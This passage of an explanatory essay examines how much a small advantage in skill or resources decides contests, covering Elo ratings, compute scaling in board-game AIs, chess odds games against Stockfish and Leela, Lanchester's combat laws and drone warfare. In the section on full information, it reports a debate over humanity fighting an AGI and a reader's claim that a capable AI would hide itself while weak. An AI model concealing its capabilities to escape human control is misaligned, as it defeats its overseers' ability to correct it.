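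The programs' results showed both plateaus, with a rise in between. Once a model had found the winning strategy, more capable models did no better. The fit was looser among the weaker models, perhaps because Chatbot Arena votes reflect what people like as well as what a model can do.

The expected score also depends on the slope between the plateaus. If each point of general rating adds only half a point in a particular game, a general lead of 400 points becomes a lead of 200 in that game, and the expected score falls from 91% to 76%. Engels and colleagues estimated that, across several other tasks, the weaker side would succeed between about 9% and 52% of the time at a general gap of 400 points.

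### Strength and computing power

Board games are one of the few settings where researchers can relate ratings to a measurable resource. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and matched each against every other on the same board size, for about 700 million games in all.

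Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used) added about 500 Elo points. Since ratings are logarithms of strength, this steady gain means that strength grows as a power of compute. Neumann and Gros put the exponent in Jones's data at about 1.3. They trained their own programs on Connect Four and Pentago and found a compute exponent of 0.55 in both games. For the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), they found exponents of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, provided that training was long enough not to limit the larger networks.

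| Resource and game | Exponent | Expected score with 10% more | Expected score with twice as much | Advantage needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, Hex | 1.3 | 53% | 71% | 34 times |
| Parameters, Connect Four | 0.88 | 52% | 65% | 185 times |
| Compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 51% | 59% | over 4,000 times |

In all these games, a 10% advantage in resources helped very little. The last column may also be unattainable, because the trend ends as a program approaches perfect play. In Connect Four, it broke down once the programs were within about 10 points of a perfect opponent. Harder games leave more room for an advantage. In Hex, each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

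Jones summarized the Hex result by saying that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. This is exactly right for an exponent of 1 and slightly too low for an exponent of 1.3. Jones noticed that the same odds arise if each player gets a number of random draws proportional to its compute and the highest draw wins, much as in Baye and Hoppe's model of research contests. Perhaps a Hex program in effect searches a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute, but Jones said the match might be a coincidence. The lower exponents in Connect Four and Pentago support that caution. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games or the design of the networks.

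Compute also helps during play, when a program searches ahead for good moves. On the largest Hex board, ten times as much training compute let a program reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the search.

Later work treats the power law as extending beyond small board games. Fogelson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and others that found the same relationship in historical chess and Go programs, some of which used no machine learning. They add that strength might keep growing with compute in a game that has no draws and no known perfect strategy, even though the win rate against any fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%.

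## How much material a stronger chess player can give away

Elo's formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. If two players are badly mismatched, the stronger one can start with a piece missing, which chess players call giving odds. Odds games measure what a difference in skill is worth in resources, because a handicap that makes the game even exactly offsets that difference.

By the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points. A player whose opponent lacks a knight has 39 points against 36, an advantage of 8%. If the opponent lacks a rook instead, the advantage is 15%. The 10% case falls between the two.

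### What a knight is worth

An extra knight helps a master much more than it helps a beginner. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's rough estimates of the rating gap that a knight offsets. The last column below applies Elo's formula to two equal players, one of whom lacks a knight, on the assumption that the knight is worth as many rating points between equals as between mismatched players.

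| Player with the extra knight | Rating gap the knight offsets | Expected score against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| International master (about 2400) | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Rated 1800 | 600 | 97% |
| Rated 1400 | 400 | 91% |
| Rated 1100 | 300 | 85% |
| Rated 900 | 200 | 76% |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 57% |

Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight seldom decides the game. If material counts as effort in the ratio form, the decisiveness exponent m is about 72 for the masters and less than 4 for the children. An 8% advantage in material is therefore almost decisive between the masters, who rarely blunder, but gives only slightly better than even odds between the children, who blunder constantly.

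### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose own rating is about 1100, used odds games to test whether superior intelligence always beats superior resources. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. With equal material, Elo's formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When Stockfish started without two bishops, titotal won two out of four. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to get a win, so titotal's win rate was roughly 2%. When Stockfish started without a knight, titotal lost every game.

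The amateur's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, the count is 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with.

titotal concluded that a modest advantage in resources can beat a vast advantage in skill. The essay was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal answered, given an extra queen. Four games without the bishops are too few to establish much (the true win rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%), but the result at queen odds was clear. It turned out to depend heavily on the choice of opponent.

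### Programs trained to play at odds

Stockfish chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will find the best replies. This works well in an equal game. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor the moves that a human would find hardest to answer.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, does much better. Its developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play under this setting got worse as more pieces were removed, especially bishops, because the network seemed to play as if they were still there. Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds. According to Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each network needed 100,000 to 500,000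 training games, typically played between Leela with a piece missing and a network that imitates human play.

The first network trained for knight odds won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, as Marcogio9 (2024) reported in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The best previous result at that handicap and speed was by the program Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches with grandmasters.

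A new search method, described in *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), brought a further gain. The program searches as usual on its own moves. On the opponent's moves, it uses a brief search to estimate how likely each reply is, then keeps those estimates fixed even if deeper search shows that some replies are blunders. It therefore continues to allow for mistakes however long it searches. Joshi compared this method with ordinary search at queen odds, against a fixed opponent.

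| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela eventually got worse at giving odds as it searched longer, because it found the answers to its own traps and stopped setting them. This is direct evidence that the results of an engine built for equal games understate what skill can achieve in unequal ones. The new search method added about 150 Elo points against humans online.

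Even before that improvement, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that its queen-odds program performed at between 2000 and 2700 on the website Lichess, depending on the speed of the game. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in games of moderate length and 1200 in fast ones. A player rated 1600 would expect to score about 9% against an opponent rated 2000, compared with titotal's 90% against Stockfish at the same odds.

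### Matches against strong players

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 38 games of classical chess that Leela played against 19 players at a Jerusalem club on 29 November 2025. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Leela started 31 of the games without a rook, and of those it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, so its performance rating was 2321, the rating at which an ordinary player would expect the same score against them.

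With so few games, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. It may also be an underestimate, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings. Leela did better against stronger players, with 9 wins, 5 draws and 3 losses against those rated 2150 or more. It often allows a draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and weaker players tend to accept the draw while stronger ones play on.

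Leela also won both of its games at knight odds, including one against the top-rated player. When it started without both knights, it won one game, drew three and lost one.

In blitz, Leela can give a rook to the best players in the world and still win most games. At three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 at rook odds against grandmasters from the top 50, a performance rating of 2909. At knight odds, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading blitz players, won one game, drew two and lost 13 (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Other top-50 players had scored only 4% in 80 games against the same version. Nakamura expected to do much better at rook odds, but lost that match 9.5 to 4.5 (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

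In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games after it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, at three minutes each, so Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, then won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best player scored 25 to 32, and nobody else got much above 30%. In a second challenge, Leela plays without either knight, and Kaufman predicted that winning would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

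### How much time pressure adds

Leela moves quickly at every time limit, so a longer game gives extra thinking time mainly to the human. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the difference between blitz and classical chess is worth about 600 Elo points at rook odds. The usual estimate for human play without odds is about 500, so most of the effect is the ordinary drop in quality when people play fast. The remaining 100 points come from comparing two very different groups of opponents. Time pressure helps the more skilled side a great deal, but there is only weak evidence that it helps more when that side gives a handicap.

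Even one extra second per move can affect how much material the stronger player can give away. In games of one minute each, Leela started without its queen and won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with Lichess ratings above 3000 at that speed. Kaufman, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), says that even the best players need an extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one, to win more games than they lose.

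The programmer Christopher Whittington objects, in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), that blitz results prove nothing because people make simple errors when short of time. Kaufman replies that a strong grandmaster in blitz plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour, and that strong players rarely agree to long matches for small prizes. The Jerusalem match supports Kaufman, since players of about 2200 strength lost with plenty of time to think. Kaufman's comparison also means that Nakamura's blitz results are weak evidence of how Leela would fare against Nakamura in a classical game.

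### When material still wins

Humans can beat Leela with enough time or enough extra material. In January 2025, before the new search method, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a classical match against it at knight odds, with two wins, five draws and one loss. After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that Leela would be evenly matched in a classical match with a player rated about 2600 at knight odds and about 2400 at rook odds. If full-strength Leela is roughly as good as titotal's Stockfish, the rook offsets more than 1,100 Elo points, although ratings for programs and people are only loosely comparable.

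When Leela plays without its queen, Kaufman, now 78, generally loses at blitz but wins at slower speeds. Against weaker players, Leela offers handicaps of up to a queen and two rooks. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated in 2024 that each extra point of material the engine gives up lowers its performance by about 70 Elo points. titotal was therefore right that a large enough imbalance in resources will defeat any amount of skill, but the imbalance needed is much larger than the experiment with Stockfish suggested.

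At these odds, Leela could not beat an opponent who made no mistakes. A larger handicap lets the human make more mistakes without losing. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. These figures use Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with a strong program's. Kaufman says that a human who loses at full queen odds has usually made at least one fairly obvious blunder.

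The value of extra material also depends on whether the player can use it. titotal did far better with two extra bishops than with an extra rook, although the traditional count puts them only one point apart. A rook starts in the corner and often comes into play late. Kaufman's estimates from the Leela games, which apply to the starting position, value a rook at about 4 pawns and a bishop at 3.5, so two bishops are worth nearly twice as much as a rook.

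Exchanges matter as much as titotal thought they did. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind in material by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, so Leela avoids even trades and keeps the position complicated. Its opponents have found ways to counter this. One amateur drew three blitz games in a row at rook odds by blocking the position with pawns and moving the king back and forth. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the challenge, and credited the later success partly to practice against the queen-odds program.

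### Who plays Leela online

By 6 December 2025, Leela's odds programs had played more than a million games on Lichess, about 70% of them at queen odds. These games are a biased sample because players choose their own handicap and speed, and a few enthusiasts play thousands. In the discussion of *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one regular opponent reported winning around 20% of about 1,400 games, many of them at speeds the player later gave up as too fast.

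People who win easily may also lose interest, while those who are losing keep playing. Nakamura planned only three games at knight odds but played 16, hoping for a second win that he didn't get. Such habits make Leela look stronger than it would in serious play. Humans who secretly consult another program make Leela look weaker, and Kaufman warns that this cheating is harder to detect in longer games. Jerusalem avoided much of the problem by offering prize money and ruling out cheating, but the sample was small.

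### Full information and fixed rules

In chess both players see the whole board, nobody can invent a new piece, and pieces can't change sides. titotal accepts that in the real world secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side. On this view, even Leela's results understate what superior intelligence could do. But titotal adds that the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a queen, for example if the world's armies acted against an AI that still relied on people for electricity and computers. A reader of the essay replied that a capable AI would avoid revealing itself while it was that weak.

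But fixed rules also help the skilled side. Leela's networks could practise hundreds of thousands of times against imitations of their opponents, at the exact game they would play. A general or a government cannot rehearse a war that way, and an untested plan may fail for reasons nobody foresaw. Hidden information can also add luck, which gives the less skilled side more chances.

Chess also limits the value of extra pieces, because each player moves only one piece at a time. A player with an extra queen gets no extra moves, whereas an army with extra soldiers may be able to use all of them at once.

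## Lanchester's linear and square laws

The advantage of having more soldiers depends on how the two sides fight. Frederick Lanchester derived the square law for battles in which every soldier can shoot at any enemy, and the linear law for battles that consist of duels.

*Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) reprinted articles that Lanchester wrote for the journal *Engineering* in late 1914. He wanted to show why a commander should concentrate his forces, and then applied the result to fleets of aircraft. *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (Osipov, 1915) gave the equations for aimed fire in a Russian military journal, apparently without knowledge of Lanchester's work. Osipov wanted to know how an army's numbers affect its casualties, because he thought many principles of tactics followed from the answer. His translators, Robert Helmbold and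 Allan Rehm, note that two American naval officers preceded both men. Jehu Chase applied calculus to the problem in a 1902 paper that stayed secret until 1972, and Bradley Fiske published a version in discrete steps in 1905.

### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose two armies have A and B soldiers. Each soldier in the first army puts α enemies out of action per minute, and each soldier in the second puts out β. If everyone always has a target in range and switches to a new one when the old one falls, an army's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

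dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes over time. In Osipov's example, 1,000 riflemen fight 800, and each man hits 0.04 enemies per unit of time. In the first unit of time, the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side loses 40. That leaves 968 against 760, so the ratio has risen from 1.25 to 1.27, and it keeps rising as the battle goes on.

A little algebra gives the final result without the intermediate steps. Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB. Both right-hand sides become −αβAB, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

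αA × dA/dt = βB × dB/dt

The left side is half the rate at which αA² changes, and the right side is half the rate at which βB² changes. The two quantities therefore always fall by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes:

αA² − βB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers. The stronger side wins, and its remaining strength equals the initial difference in strength between the two sides. In Osipov's example, 1,000 men fight 800 equally effective men, and the larger army has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors.

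In the 10% case, 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality. The difference between the squares is 210,000, and its square root, about 458, is the number of soldiers who survive in the larger army. The larger army therefore loses about 642 soldiers while destroying an army of 1,000.

### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Lanchester contrasted modern battles with ancient ones, in which a man with a sword ordinarily fought one opponent at a time. A general might bring twice as many men to part of the field, but about the same number on each side could use their weapons. If n duels are under way, the first army loses βn soldiers a minute and the second loses αn, while any extra soldiers wait their turn. The first army thus loses β soldiers for every α that the second loses, which means that

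αA − βB = constant

This linear law also applies to unaimed fire, as when artillery shells a wood where the enemy is hiding. The number of soldiers hit then depends both on how many guns are firing and on how many soldiers are in the wood:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

The constants now measure each shooter's effect on each possible target. Multiplying the first equation by α and the second by β makes the right-hand sides equal, so αA and βB fall by the same amount. A larger army fires more shells but also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel out.

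Under the linear law, 1,100 soldiers who fight 1,000 of equal quality lose as many as they kill, so 100 survive. The larger army is certain to win under either law, since both are deterministic unless a modeller adds random hits. Both win-probability curves jump from 0% to 100% where the sides are equal, as the ratio form does when the decisiveness exponent is infinite. The winner's losses differ between the two laws, which matters if it has to fight again. The 458 soldiers who survive under the square law can still beat a fresh enemy force of 400, but the 100 who survive under the linear law can't.

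### Trading numbers for quality

Two armies are equally strong under the square law if αA² equals βB², and under the linear law if αA equals βB. An outnumbered army can therefore compensate with better soldiers or weapons, but they must be much better under the square law than under the linear law.

| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Effectiveness needed per soldier, square law | Effectiveness needed per soldier, linear law |
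|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 1.21 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 3 times |
| 10 to 1 | 100 times | 10 times |

Lanchester explained the difference with machine guns. Suppose one machine-gunner does as much damage per minute as 16 riflemen. Under the square law, it takes 250 gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 that dividing 1,000 by 16 gives. The enemy has a quarter as many targets, so each gunner attracts as much fire as four riflemen would have and lasts a quarter as long. Each gunner therefore does 16 times a rifleman's damage per minute for a quarter of the time, or four times as much in total.

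Under the square law, a 10% advantage in numbers leaves the winner with more survivors than a 10% advantage in effectiveness. If two armies of 1,000 fight to the end and the soldiers in one are 10% more effective, about 302 of them survive. If the soldiers are equally effective but one army has 1,100, about 458 of the larger army survive. Under the linear law the difference is small, with about 91 survivors when the advantage is in effectiveness and 100 when it is in numbers.

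The law that applies can change during a battle. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where each side can only fire at the general area the other holds, the linear law applies. The gunners then have a strength of 1,600 (16 per gunner) against 1,200, and win with 25 men left. If the riflemen rush forward until they can aim at individual gunners, the square law applies instead. Even if half of them die on the way, the remaining 600 have a strength of 360,000 against the gunners' 160,000, and win with about 447 men left. Lanchester found it surprising that the side facing the deadlier weapon is the one that needs to get close.

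### Concentrating force

Under the square law, an army can beat an enemy of equal size by fighting it in parts. If 1,000 soldiers catch half of an enemy force of 1,000 alone, they destroy that half and lose 134 of their own. The remaining 866 then destroy the other half, and 707 survive. In a series of duels, this manoeuvre would give no advantage, because each half of the enemy would kill 500 soldiers before being destroyed.

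The gain can easily outweigh a 10% advantage. If the army of 1,100 splits into two groups of 550 and the army of 1,000 fights them one at a time, the smaller army wins with about 628 survivors. The larger army loses its advantage even if it detaches only 106 soldiers, provided the enemy can destroy them before the main force returns.

In one of Lanchester's examples, an army of 50,000 fights an army of 40,000 and then another of 30,000. The two sides are equal in strength, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine before fighting, they have nearly twice the strength of the army of 50,000. He also calculated that Britain would need about 40% more battleships if it divided its fleet into two equal parts that an enemy could attack separately.

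Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar assumed that 40 British ships would meet 46 French and Spanish ones. If the two whole fleets fought each other, the square law gives the larger fleet victory with about 23 ships left. Nelson planned to occupy the enemy's leading ships with a small force while the rest of his fleet overwhelmed the others. Suppose 8 British ships hold up 23 of the enemy while 32 attack the other 23. The 8 are lost and the 32 win, leaving each fleet with about 22 ships. The British have very slightly more, so they win the final fight with five or six ships left. A fleet with 13% fewer ships therefore wins narrowly, at least if the two halves of the enemy fleet can't help each other in time.

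Lanchester thought the square law fit naval battles better than land battles, because gunners always aim at a particular ship and a fleet cannot dig trenches. He expected it to fit air battles too, since aircraft can attack from above and below as well as from every side.

### RAND's case for mass

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation apply the square law to aircraft flown by AI. Their advice to the US military includes using AI in ways that exploit mass. They begin their comparison of quantity with quality with the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, and the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that the analysis gives the jet an advantage in lethality of about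 9 to 1. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage. Burdette and colleagues suggest that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage in quality that any side can get against a sophisticated rival.

The report also gives a reason numbers may become cheaper. China's crewed J-20 fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Robotic aircraft need no life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles. If a crewed jet were worth nine robots in lethality, three robots per jet would match a crewed force at about 64% of the cost. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more to make up for its poorer weapons.

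The calculation depends heavily on the square law. Under the linear law, it would take nine robots to match each jet, at nearly twice the cost. The choice of law also determines who wins in an example that ScienceBlog takes from the analysis, in which 950 cheap drones fight 300 jets with the same 9 to 1 advantage. The drones win with about 304 left under the square law, but the jets win with about 194 left under the linear law.

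If the drones win this battle, the jets can't be killing nine aircraft for every one they lose, as ScienceBlog describes, because at that ratio they would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 jets. Under the square law, a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality produces 9-to-1 losses only while the two sides have equal numbers. Here the drones outnumber the jets by more than three to one, so the jets destroy fewer than three drones for each jet lost at the start, and about two for each jet lost over the whole battle. An air force that infers the quality of its aircraft from past exchange ratios has to correct for the numbers on each side, or it may badly misjudge the next battle.

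The two sides in the example are also nearly equal in strength. The side with the jets would win if it had 317 instead of 300. The square law is therefore a better basis for a general preference for numbers than for a confident prediction about any two forces of similar strength.

The square law may also not describe air combat. In *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that the law did not hold at the tactical level, contrary to Lanchester's expectation. This weakens the claim that three Mustangs offset one jet, although cheap drones could still be good value for other reasons.

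Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, also uses Lanchester's laws to explain the effect of cheap drones in Ukraine. But Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, points out that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing forces deadly. The two views are compatible, because the advantage described by the square law comes from concentrating fire, which an army can do without crowding its soldiers together. Long-range drones may be able to converge on a target from widely separated launch sites. An army that has to gather in one place before attacking is a better target for artillery.

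### The assumptions that matter most for a small edge

Both laws assume that each soldier's effectiveness stays constant, that no reinforcements arrive, and that nobody retreats before one side is destroyed. The square law also assumes that everyone is in range of the enemy. A side with a very large advantage can usually win even if some of these assumptions are wrong, but if the advantage is only 10%, small errors in them could change who wins.

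Effectiveness is the hardest quantity to estimate. Lanchester accepted that training and morale could not go into an equation, and limited his calculations to weapons. The army of 1,000 wins under the square law if experience or good cover makes its soldiers more than 21% better than their opponents, and under the linear law if they are more than 10% better. It would be easy to misjudge effectiveness by that much. When one side has twice the numbers, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of four to reverse the predicted result under the square law.

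Artillery could also easily change the balance. Osipov estimated from past battles that one cannon was worth about 100 infantrymen, which is the difference between the two armies in the 10% case. A reinforcement of 100 soldiers would make up the same difference if it arrived before the fighting started.

A lack of room is less serious, as long as the larger army can replace its losses. Suppose only 500 soldiers from each side can fight at a time, and reserves step in as others fall. At first the two sides lose equal numbers, as in a series of duels. The smaller side runs out of reserves first, and from then on it has fewer soldiers in the front line. The larger side wins with about 316 soldiers left, more than the 100 under the linear law but fewer than the 458 under the square law, where all soldiers can fight from the start.

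The assumption of a fight to the end matters more, because a small advantage takes time to build up. Osipov knew that armies rarely fight until one is destroyed, and estimated that a side gives up after losing about 20% of its men. In the 10% case under the square law, the larger army has lost 16% by the time the smaller one has lost 20%. If the larger army is a little less determined and gives up at 15%, it loses the battle, because the smaller army has lost only 18.5% at that point. With 2,000 soldiers against 1,000, the larger army has lost less than 5% when the smaller one gives up, so a moderate difference in determination would not change the result.

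Helmbold and Rehm say that researchers no longer accept the idea of a fixed breaking point. This makes a small advantage even less reliable, because a commander who is slightly ahead can't be sure the enemy will give up first.

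## How scale and repetition turn a small edge into near-certainty

A side with 10% more strength wins 52.4% of the time under the ratio form with m at 1, but always wins under Lanchester's deterministic laws. Adding luck to Lanchester's laws narrows this gap in small battles but leaves it almost unchanged in large ones. The result depends on how many separate chance events decide the contest. Over many events, good and bad luck largely cancel out, while even a small edge accumulates.

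### A series of rounds

Suppose a contest goes to whichever side wins more rounds, and the stronger side has a 52.4% chance of winning each round, independently of the others. After n rounds, the stronger side leads by 0.048n rounds on average, while luck typically shifts the lead by about √n rounds in either direction. Over 101 rounds, the average lead is about 5 rounds and the typical shift from luck is about 10. Over 10,001 rounds, they are about 480 and 100. The stronger side therefore wins 68% of the time over 101 rounds, 93% over 1,001, and more than 99.99% over 10,001.

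A side with half the edge needs four times as many rounds to have the same chance of overall victory. The decisiveness exponent, m, for a whole series grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If m is 1 in each round, it is about 8 for a series of 101 rounds and 25 for a series of 1,001. A researcher who measures m in skirmishes could therefore get a very different value from one who measures it in whole campaigns, and both could be right.

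Repetition helps the stronger side only if the outcome depends on the total across all rounds. A side that has to win four rounds in a row, with a 52.4% chance in each, succeeds 7.5% of the time, barely more than the 6.25% it would have with even odds. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, call knockout tournaments efficient but unfair, because they need few games but leave even weak teams a realistic chance of the title. Leagues are fairer but slow, because the best team's edge over its nearest rival shrinks as the number of teams grows. *How to Choose a Champion* shows that the number of games needed to identify the best team reliably grows with the cube of the number of teams, so a league with twice as many teams needs about eight times as many games.

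### Adding chance to the square law

*The OK Corral and the Power of the Law* (Williams and McIlroy, 1998) models a gunfight between two lines of very poor shots who fire until one side is dead. Every surviving gunman is equally likely to make the next kill. If 110 face 100, the larger side makes the first kill with probability 110/210, or 52.4%, as in the ratio form with m = 1. But the fight lasts for well over 100 kills, and the odds change after each one.

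*Theory of Combat* had already given exact solutions for the linear and square laws with chance, but they are cumbersome. Kingman (1999), in *Martingales in the OK Corral*, proved a much simpler approximation for large forces of similar size. If a gunmen face b, the first side's chance of winning is about

p1 = Φ(√3 (a − b) / √(a + b))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its average. The table compares this with a version of the linear law in which each casualty is equally likely to fall on either side, so the larger army's only advantage is that it can afford more losses.

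| Forces | Square law with chance | Linear law with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 110 against 100 | 88% | 76% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

Kingman's formula agrees closely with exact calculations. Ernst and Grigorescu (2016), in *Asymptotics for the time of ruin in the war of attrition*, give 89.0% for 105 against 95 and 98.6% for 520 against 480, and the formula gives the same figures. (A limit theorem in the same paper implies about 85% for 105 against 95, which contradicts the paper's table and appears to be an error.) Even for 12 against 10, the formula gives 77%, close to the exact chance of 76.8% that Kearney and Martin (2019) calculate in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*.

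In Lanchester's original law, the difference between the squares of the two forces stays constant. When deaths are random, it stays constant only on average, and each death moves it up or down by roughly the total number of gunmen still alive. The typical size of the total movement is the square root of the sum of the squared steps, and that sum is about N³/3 if N gunmen start the fight.

For 110 against 100, the difference between the squares starts at 2,100, and luck changes it with a standard deviation of √(210³/3), or about 1,757. The larger side loses only if luck reduces the difference by at least 2,100, or 2,100/1,757 = 1.2 standard deviations, which happens about 12% of the time. If both armies are 100 times larger, the initial difference is 10,000 times larger, but the standard deviation is only 1,000 times larger.

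Kingman notes that a lead of more than twice the square root of the total number of gunmen gives a better than 99.97% chance of winning. A side with 10% more gunmen reaches this point at 924 against 840. Williams and McIlroy's figures for the average number of survivors also show that chance matters much less once one side has a small lead. When 8,192 gunmen face 8,192, the original square law predicts no survivors, but with chance included the winner has about 904 men left on average. At 8,320 against 8,064, a 3% lead, the original law predicts 2,048 survivors, and including chance lowers the average only to 2,024.

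As in the original law, making soldiers more effective helps less than increasing their number by the same percentage. Kearney and Martin's more general formula implies that 100 soldiers who are each 10% more effective beat 100 ordinary soldiers about 72% of the time, compared with 88% for an army that is 10% larger. With 1,000 soldiers on each side, the more effective army wins about 97% of the time.

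The larger army would win slightly more often if its advantage didn't snowball. If its chance of making each kill stayed at 52.4% throughout the battle, 110 gunmen would beat 100 about 92% of the time instead of 88%. The smaller army may be lucky early on, and under the square law this luck improves its odds for the rest of the battle.

In some contests, early luck matters so much that further rounds hardly help the stronger side. *First to reach n game* (2025) compares series with fixed odds to series governed by a Pólya urn, in which each win makes the next one more likely. Suppose an urn holds 11 red balls and 10 black ones, and a player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Red has a 52.4% chance on the first draw, but after a million draws the chance that red has come up more often is still only about 59%, because the early draws largely fix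 the proportions in the urn.

### When every round shares the same luck

The main objection to these calculations is that luck in real conflicts is often shared across engagements. A bad plan, a storm or a broken code can affect all of them at once. The Allies fought German submarines over hundreds of Atlantic convoys, and when they could read the submarines' Enigma signals, they could use them to protect many of those convoys.

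Suppose the stronger side's chance of winning each round still averages 52.4%, but shared luck raises or lowers it by the same amount in every round of a given war. It might be 57% throughout one war and 47% throughout another. The table assumes these shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points.

| Rounds | No shared luck | Shocks of 2 points | Shocks of 5 points |
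|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 101 | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| 1,001 | 93% | 82% | 68% |
| 10,001 | over 99.99% | 88% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 68% |

In a very long war, whichever side has the better chance per round is almost certain to win. The stronger side then loses only if the shock pushes its chance per round below 50%, and extra rounds don't make that less likely. With shocks of 5 points, this happens 32% of the time. When m is 1, a 5-point shock is equivalent to about a 20% change in relative strength, so the 10% edge is about half the size of a typical shock.

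Shared luck is also hard to detect in short contests. Over 101 rounds, shocks of 5 points reduce the stronger side's chance of winning only from 68% to 63%. Someone who measured the odds in a few skirmishes and assumed they were independent could be badly overconfident about a long war.

The same problem affects the square law. Suppose a common cause typically multiplies or divides one army's effectiveness by about 1.2. An army of 1,100 then beats an army of 1,000 about 82% of the time instead of 99.99%. If both armies were a thousand times larger, the bigger one would still win only 83% of the time.

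This objection applies mainly to small edges. A side with twice its rival's strength wins 67% of rounds when m is 1, and shocks of 5 percentage points would almost never bring that below half. Shared luck can also average out if it changes often enough. If a war consists of nine campaigns, each with thousands of rounds and its own independent shock of 5 points, the side with the small edge wins each campaign 68% of the time and wins most of the campaigns 88% of the time. Adding campaigns would then raise its chances far more than adding rounds to each one.

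### Real contests with many trials or few

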